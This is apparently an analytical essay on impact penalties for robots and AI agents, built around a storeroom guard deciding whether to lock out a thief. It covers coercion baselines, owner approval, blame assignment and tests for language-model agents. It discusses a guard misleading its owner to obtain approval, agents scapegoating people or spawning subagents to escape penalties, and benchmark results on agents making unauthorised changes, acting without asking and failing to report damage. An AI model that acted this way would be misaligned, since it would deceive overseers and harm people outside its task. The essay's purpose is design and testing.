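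Each side is right about some robots, because whether a robot should be penalized for a loss it could have prevented depends on its duties. In another example, Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who neglects a duty to treat a patient with a doctor who gives the treatment, but they compare a passer-by who has no duty of care with someone who does nothing. By analogy, the guard should be penalized for thefts it could have stopped, and the cleaning robot should not. Penalizing every robot for every preventable loss would also give a robot more duties the more it was able to do. A cleaning robot that could operate all the locks on a street would have a reason to watch for burglars instead of cleaning.

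Even a guard should be penalized only for losses it could have prevented. The definition of harm in *Quantifying Harm* has this property. Under that definition, if the customary tip is \$20 but a diner has only \$5 and hands it all over, the waiter suffers no harm. Likewise, if the storeroom lock is broken and the guard has no other way to protect the parcel, the guard is not penalized for the theft.

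### Does a locked-out thief lose anything?

A locked-out thief's missed theft counts as a loss of 20 under an inaction baseline but as no loss under an entitlement baseline. Philosophers have a similar dispute about coercion and freedom.

In his 1969 article on coercion, Robert Nozick examines when a proposal is a threat, meaning that it would make someone worse off if they refused. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that Nozick compares the proposal with a baseline, either the normally expected course of events or the morally required one. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning offers to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. The inaction baseline resembles the normally expected course of events, and the entitlement baseline resembles the morally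 required one.

When the two standards disagree, Nozick uses the course of events that the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. The rule works badly for a thief, who prefers the course of events that includes the theft. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* notes that the baseline for a robbery victim could be what she expects, wants or has a right to keep. All three give the same answer for the victim. The thief may expect and want the parcel but has no right to it, so a designer has to choose which baseline to use.

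Expectations are also unstable. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. Customers are worse off than before, but the merchant is making a poorer offer, not a threat. A thief who has emptied the storeroom every week for a year would also be worse off after the owner fits a lock, but nobody would think the owner had wronged the thief.

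In political philosophy, the strongest support for the entitlement baseline comes from a moralised idea of liberty, which Bader's *Liberty and justice* attributes to Nozick. On this view, people are free to do what they have a right to do unless someone prevents them by violating their rights, in which case they are unfree. They are neither free nor unfree to do what they have no right to do, so stopping them does not reduce their liberty. No one has a right to steal, so the lock-out should have no penalty.

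G. A. Cohen rejected this way of talking about property. A fence protects the landowner's freedom to use the field, but it also stops walkers from crossing it, and Cohen held that this interferes with their freedom whether or not the fence is just. On this view, the thief's loss of 20 is real, and a formula should count it and weigh it against other considerations. Crediting the owner's gain does that. Both views favour locking out the original thief, but if the thief's values are four times as large, the formula that credits gains scores the lock-out at −13, while the entitlement baseline still scores it at 7.

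Ordinary language supports Cohen. *Against Moralized Freedom*, an essay published on a libertarian website, points out that on the moralised view a justly imprisoned criminal would still be free, because nobody has violated the criminal's rights. Kiener reports a similar argument that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, even if the threat is legitimate.

The prisoner example also shows a risk in the formula. If the designer decides that thieves forfeit their freedom when they enter the storeroom, the thief's entitlement falls to zero. A lock-in then scores 9 and a lock-out scores 7, so the guard imprisons the thief to save effort. The entitlement baseline prevents this only if the designer specifies that a thief has no right to the parcel but keeps the right to leave.

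Cohen also accused Nozick of arguing in a circle, because Nozick defines justice in terms of freedom and freedom in terms of rights. Bader accepts that moralised liberty cannot show which property rights are just, since someone who favours equal shares could build those into the definition instead. The formula is just as neutral, because a designer who believed the parcel ought to belong to the thief would set the thief's entitlement at 60, and the lock-out would score −13 again. This seriously weakens liberty as an argument for property. It matters less to an owner who only wants a robot to apply existing legal rights, but the formula offers no protection if those laws are unjust.

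Bader links the dispute to whether liberty is a good to promote or a claim to respect. Someone who wants to promote valuable opportunities counts them even when using them would be wrong, much as attainable utility does. Someone who wants to respect claims considers only whether an interference violates one. The second view fits a robot that is penalized for the losses it causes but not for those it allows.

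A designer can use different baselines for different kinds of loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on the question at issue. A robot could use an inaction baseline for vases and use entitlements only for conflicts between people. The designer would then have far fewer entitlements to list.

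### Raising the reward for protection

With the unrepaired penalty, the guard locks the thief out once the reward for a safe parcel exceeds 23. A reward of 30 gives the same three scores as the entitlement baseline without requiring a theory of property.

The two formulas give different results when the danger is a leaking roof, because there is no thief whose loss would offset the larger reward. If moving the parcel takes 3 points off the robot's score, a guard with a reward of 10 will do up to 7 points of harm to the neighbours to save it, and a guard with a reward of 30 will do up to 27.

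Setting the reward high enough for difficult thieves makes this worse. If the thief's values are four times as large, the reward must exceed 83. Against an ordinary thief, a guard with that reward would still prefer acting to doing nothing, even if acting did nearly 60 points of harm to bystanders.

A large reward also makes small differences in reliability valuable. Suppose locking the storeroom works nine times in ten, while locking the whole building always works but costs the neighbours $B$. Either action costs the robot 3, and the thief loses 20 only if it succeeds. With a reward of $R$, the guard locks the building when

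$$0.1R - 2 > B.$$

At a reward of 30, it does so only if the neighbours lose less than 1. At a reward of 1,000, it does so whenever they lose less than 98.

Raising the reward weakens everyone's protection, whereas reducing only the thief's weight would leave the neighbours' protection intact. A higher reward is therefore best suited to a storeroom where the thief is the only person the robot can affect. It does not help the cleaning robot, which has no reward tied to the parcel.

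### Asking someone first

A designer could let the owner exempt an action from the penalty by approving it. Once the owner approves the lock-out, the thief's loss of 20 no longer counts and the lock-out scores 7. The lock-in still scores −51. If the owner could approve the lock-in too, it would score 9 and the guard would choose it. The designer therefore has to limit what an owner may authorise, which means writing a short list of entitlements, in this case the thief's.

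The penalty may also apply to asking for approval. An inaction baseline compares asking with staying silent, which would let the theft succeed. If the robot predicts that the owner will say yes, it also predicts that the thief will lose 20 as a result of the question. A losses-only penalty on the question then cancels the benefit of the approval, and the guard is back at −13. An absolute-change penalty would add another 60 for what the owner keeps. The exemption must therefore cover the question as well as the action.

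Under the definition of interference that Krakovna and colleagues use, a cleaning robot that asks about the door is interfering, whereas a guard that asks is doing its job. The cleaning robot also gains nothing by asking, because it still loses 3 for effort if the lock-out is approved. A small reward for accurate reports would give it an incentive to report, but not to lock anyone in or out.

Approval also gives the guard a reason to mislead the owner. Suppose the visitor is a thief with probability $p$ and the owner's approval removes the penalty whoever the visitor is. An approved lock-out then has an expected score of $10p - 3$, so the guard benefits from approval whenever $p$ is above 30%. It could make approval more likely by mentioning the suspicious bag and leaving out the delivery uniform. Showing the owner the camera image directly would help. Keeping the courier's losses in the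 formula after approval would also help, because it restores the 77% threshold.

Delay is a harder problem. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. Its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take control, but the crash will come in 8. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though less severely than the collision would have. If the only options are to hit the fence or do nothing, Beckers and colleagues classify the injury as harm but not "strict" harm, because doing nothing would have been worse. The manufacturer can argue that the car's choice was therefore justified. Bob claims that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If alerting the driver is included as an option, and Bob is right, the injury is a strict harm.

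The storeroom guard has the same problem if the thief needs 8 seconds to reach the door and the owner needs 10 to answer. If the guard must wait for approval, and the owner answers in time with probability $a$, the owner's expected loss is $60(1-a)$, which is 30 when $a$ is one half. A thief who knows the rule can lower $a$ by coming when the owner is asleep or by jamming the robot's connection.

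The owner could reduce the problem by approving short lock-outs in advance. The guard would lock the door at once, ask, and open it again if the owner objected. A courier would be delayed by a few seconds instead of missing the delivery. This would work much less well for a lock-in, because the visitor would already have been imprisoned by the time the owner objected.

The designer also needs to model the option to ask the owner and how long the owner takes to answer. If the model leaves out the option to ask, locking the door without permission will look like the only alternative to a theft. If it assumes that the owner always answers at once, the guard will wait for an answer while the thief walks in.

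## Testing a repaired penalty

A repair that works in one storeroom may fail when the door, the visitor or the robot's task changes. The six tests proposed below are meant to find such failures. They reuse the storeroom figures, in which a guard earns 10 for a safe parcel and loses 3 for locking the thief out or 1 for locking the thief in.

The reviewer should run each test with the normal task reward and again with that reward set to zero, to isolate the effect of the penalty. The designer should write down the correct behavior for each test beforehand, because it depends on the robot's role, and a guard has duties that a cleaning robot doesn't.

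### Six tests

| Test | What to measure | A pass | What a fail reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief and a diner in matching worlds | How often the robot stops each of them | It stops only the thief | The formula ignores entitlement |
| A door the robot opened | Whether the door is shut when the thief arrives, and stays shut | The robot shuts it for good | The baseline restarts at every step, or the robot offsets its own work |
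| A gentle and a harsh method | How much effort the robot will spend to avoid the harsh one | It uses the gentle method whenever that works | The thief's losses count for too little |
| Rescaled attacker values | The factor at which the robot's choice changes | The choice never changes | The formula compares people's values without a common unit |
| A courier who looks like a thief | Harm to couriers, and thefts that succeed | No imprisonment, and no more lock-outs than the owner accepts | A label can remove someone's protection |
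| A theft that helps the robot | The benefit at which the robot stops protecting the parcel | It never helps the thief, and a guard still locks the door | The robot doesn't pay for harm that others do |

The matching worlds should have the same map, movements and task rewards, and differ only in whether the owner agreed to the removal. The robot must be able to observe that agreement, or no formula could pass. *The Helpful Agent Problem* similarly pairs each trap task with a matched twin where the favour can't harm the absent team. A cleaning robot with no duty to intervene passes if locking the thief out scores −3, the deduction for effort. A lower score means the impact penalty is discouraging the robot from locking the thief out.

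In the door test, the reviewer should keep watching after the robot has finished, in case it offsets its work by reopening the door. A second version, in which the owner left the door open, checks whether the robot deals with dangers it didn't create.

The reviewer can test the choice of method by gradually raising the cost of the lock-out. A guard that gives the thief's losses zero weight fails at the original costs. With an entitlement baseline, the guard keeps using the lock-out until its cost reaches 10, and then stands by. The reviewer should also make the lock-out less reliable, and then remove it.

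The rescaling test needs factors below 1 as well as above it. Under the plain sum of returns, the guard allows the theft when the factor is above 3.35 and imprisons the thief when it is below 0.05. With an entitlement baseline, the guard no longer allows the theft at high factors but still imprisons the thief at low ones, so a reviewer who tried only factors above 1 would miss the remaining fault.

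For the courier test, the reviewer should supply misleading evidence, such as a false tip from the real thief. The reviewer should also total the results for couriers and thieves separately. Overman and Bayati warn that their method controls a long-run rate of harm and is less suited to rare catastrophes. If one visitor in 100 is a thief, a robot that never stops a theft has a harm rate of 1%, well within a 5% target.

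Their experiments with text games also suggest a fair way to score a guard. They count only the violations the agent could have avoided, by subtracting the number of violations in the least harmful available action.

### Clinginess and scapegoating

The sixth test depends on a trade-off that Turner described between clinginess and scapegoating. A clingy agent avoids breaking vases and also stops people from breaking them, while a scapegoating agent gets people to break the vases for it.

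Suppose a robot pushes a vase to the left, and a person who can now reach it decides to break it. If the robot is penalized for every difference from a world in which it did nothing, the penalty includes the broken vase. This gives the robot a reason to control what the person does, a problem called clinginess. Turner proposed a step-by-step comparison that leaves out the effects of other people's choices. This removes the clinginess, but a robot with the goal of breaking the vase could threaten the person into doing it and receive no penalty.

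Turner's example of a forest fire shows why it is hard to separate coercion from ordinary influence. An agent might light the fire, persuade someone to light it, provoke someone by accident, or set off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. In each case the fire happens if the agent acts and doesn't otherwise. Turner saw no way to separate the two without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

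One reply to Turner was that holding people still is itself a large effect, so a robot penalized for people's reactions might avoid influencing them. That wouldn't always be enough in the storeroom, where a late guard penalized for thefts it allows still imprisons the thief.

In the sixth test, the parcel stands where a cleaning robot has to sweep, so a theft saves the robot 5 points of effort. The door starts either locked or open. Unlocking it takes 1 point of effort, and locking it takes 3. The table uses an entitlement baseline throughout.

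| What the robot pays for | Locked door: leave it | Locked door: unlock it | Open door: leave it | Open door: lock it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only harm it does directly | 0 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Losses it causes, including through the thief | 0 | −56 | 5 | −3 |
| Losses it causes or allows | 0 | −56 | −55 | −3 |

If the penalty covers only the harm the robot does directly, it treats the theft as the thief's doing alone, so the robot has a reason to leave the thief free and lets the thief in. A penalty that also covers losses the robot causes through the thief prevents this, but the robot still gains by not locking a door that is already open. It locks that door only if the penalty also covers losses it allows, which makes the robot responsible for every theft it could prevent.

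A guard needs a larger benefit before it allows a theft. If it is penalised only for losses it causes, it still locks the open door as long as the theft would save it less than 7 points. The reviewer can raise the benefit until the guard leaves the door open, then compare that benefit with the owner's loss of 60. A designer could also withhold task credit for anything that a theft makes easier, if the robot can recognise the theft.

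An agent can also weaken a penalty on its own abilities by creating other agents to act for it, as *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains.

### Dividing the blame

Turner guessed that a better formula might use something like the Shapley value, which divides a joint result according to what each participant contributes. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) developed a faster method, called RECON, for robots that do little or no harm separately but cause problems together, for example by blocking a narrow corridor with large shelves.

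A central monitor first calculates the joint penalty $R_N(s)$. For each robot $i$, it then finds the lowest penalty that robot could have achieved by changing only what it controls, such as the size of its shelf. The robot's share of the blame is

$$B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s), \qquad b_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(R_N^{*} + \epsilon + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\Big).$$

Here $R_N^{*}$ is the largest possible joint penalty, $s'$ ranges over the states that robot $i$ could have brought about, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A robot that could have prevented more of the harm is assigned more blame. Each robot then replans, giving priority to its own task and then to reducing its blame.

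In simulations of a warehouse, a kitchen and underwater sampling near coral, RECON reduced side effects more than the alternatives did, even though only half the robots changed their plans. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested two real robots on a map where some side effects were unavoidable.

| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.33% |
| Difference reward, a simpler form of blame assignment | 38.86% |
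| Considerate reward, adapted for several agents | 46.83% |
| RECON, extended to predict unseen cases | 10.33% |

The paper suggests that the considerate reward did worst because each robot received a smaller penalty and so took less care. The improvement with RECON is large, but it was measured on one map with two cooperative robots.

In the storeroom, the robot and the thief could each have prevented the theft, so each would receive 30, half of the joint penalty of 60. If the robot subtracted this penalty from its reward, it would give up 3 in reward to lock the door. But under RECON's own ordering, the task comes first, so the robot would lock the door only if this didn't delay its sweeping by more than the designer allows. The thief's penalty would have no effect, because a thief doesn't accept penalties from the owner's monitor.

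The robot's share also shrinks as the number of robots grows. If 20 robots could each have locked the door, each would receive a penalty of 60/21, or about 2.9, which is less than the effort of locking it, so none of them would have a reason to act. A robot with a broken lock would still receive a penalty of 20 if it were alone with the thief, because the term $R_N^{*}$ gives everyone some blame. RECON also relies on the designer's joint penalty, so somebody still has to decide whether a locked-out thief has lost anything.

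Blame can also disappear when several agents cause the same harm. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) measures how far one agent reduces another's available moves. If two agents block the same moves, removing only one makes no difference, so an individual measure gives both a score of zero. The paper's group measure removes both agents' actions at once, so it detects the obstruction.

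The same could happen if two robots each left a different door open and the thief needed only one. Neither robot could have prevented the theft alone, but together they could have, so the reviewer should test robots together as well as separately.

### Testing language-model agents

In a grid world, the reviewer can calculate every score and check whether a formula ranks actions correctly, but this doesn't show whether an agent built on a language model will follow that ranking. The agent's choices depend on its training and prompts, and it has to work out from emails, files and tool outputs who is entitled to what. It may also find actions that the reviewer never listed, such as changing a permission or asking another agent for help.

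Recent results give good reason to test a repaired penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 models on 201 office tasks. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. When a request was ambiguous, they acted without asking in 38.8% of runs. A guard that can't tell a courier from a thief has a similar choice between acting and asking.

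*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 coding tasks. The 186 tasks closest to the gentle-and-harsh test have a reasonable request, no attacker, and both safe and risky ways to do the work. Excluding runs where the models failed or refused unnecessarily, they did harm in 68.3% of runs on these tasks. Both benchmarks include deliberate traps, and newer models have since appeared, so the figures aren't estimates of how often today's agents do harm in ordinary use. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent will protect someone from an attacker.

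Scoring such a test raises the same problem as clinginess and scapegoating. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts the changes an agent makes beyond those the user authorised, so an agent that watches a theft and changes nothing gets a perfect score. *Agent-Diff* (2026) instead compares the whole state before and after, and requires the task to account for every change outside a list of ignored fields. This would detect the missing parcel, but it would also count a theft that the agent couldn't have prevented.

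A reviewer can separate the two cases by replaying the run. *The Helpful Agent Problem* counts a favour as harmful if undoing only that favour repairs the damage. If the agent allowed a theft, the reviewer can replay the run with the door locked and check whether the parcel is still stolen.

The comparison still has to cover the whole state. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 20 cases of damage across three models on its main task, and the task's own checker passed 18 of them because it didn't examine the damaged fields. The agent's own report can't replace the comparison either. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) found that agents left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials in which they caused damage, mostly because they ran out of turns.

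The surrounding software can also hide a fault. Kaya and colleagues found that, with default settings, 3.0% to 16.8% of trials ended in permanent data loss, depending on which small model they tested. The rate varied almost as much across database systems, from 0% to 15%, partly because some systems made mistakes easier to undo. A robot may likewise pass the test only because it lacks the key to the inner door. The reviewer should give it the key in a sandbox and record what it attempts as well as what it achieves.

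A guard that can't work the lock can also look like one that chooses not to use it, but the two need different repairs. When Hu and colleagues ran the same 100 tasks with three different agent programs, the average rate of harm stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%, but the share of runs in which the agent failed or refused unnecessarily rose from 11.3% with one program to 22.1% with another.

A test of a repaired penalty should report help and harm together. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, telling agents to edit only what their own task required cut the share of tasks with a favour from 86% to zero. A cleaning robot with that instruction would leave diners alone, but it would also ignore thieves. Feedback that identified which earlier change had caused damage worked better than both that instruction and the explicit penalty on harmful favours. On trap tasks, it cut the share of favours that caused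 harm to 20.7%, while the share of tasks with a favour rose to 87%.

Because these agents' choices vary between runs, one success is weak evidence. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20 of 20 independent runs. The reviewer needs 59 straight passes to bring that chance below 5%.
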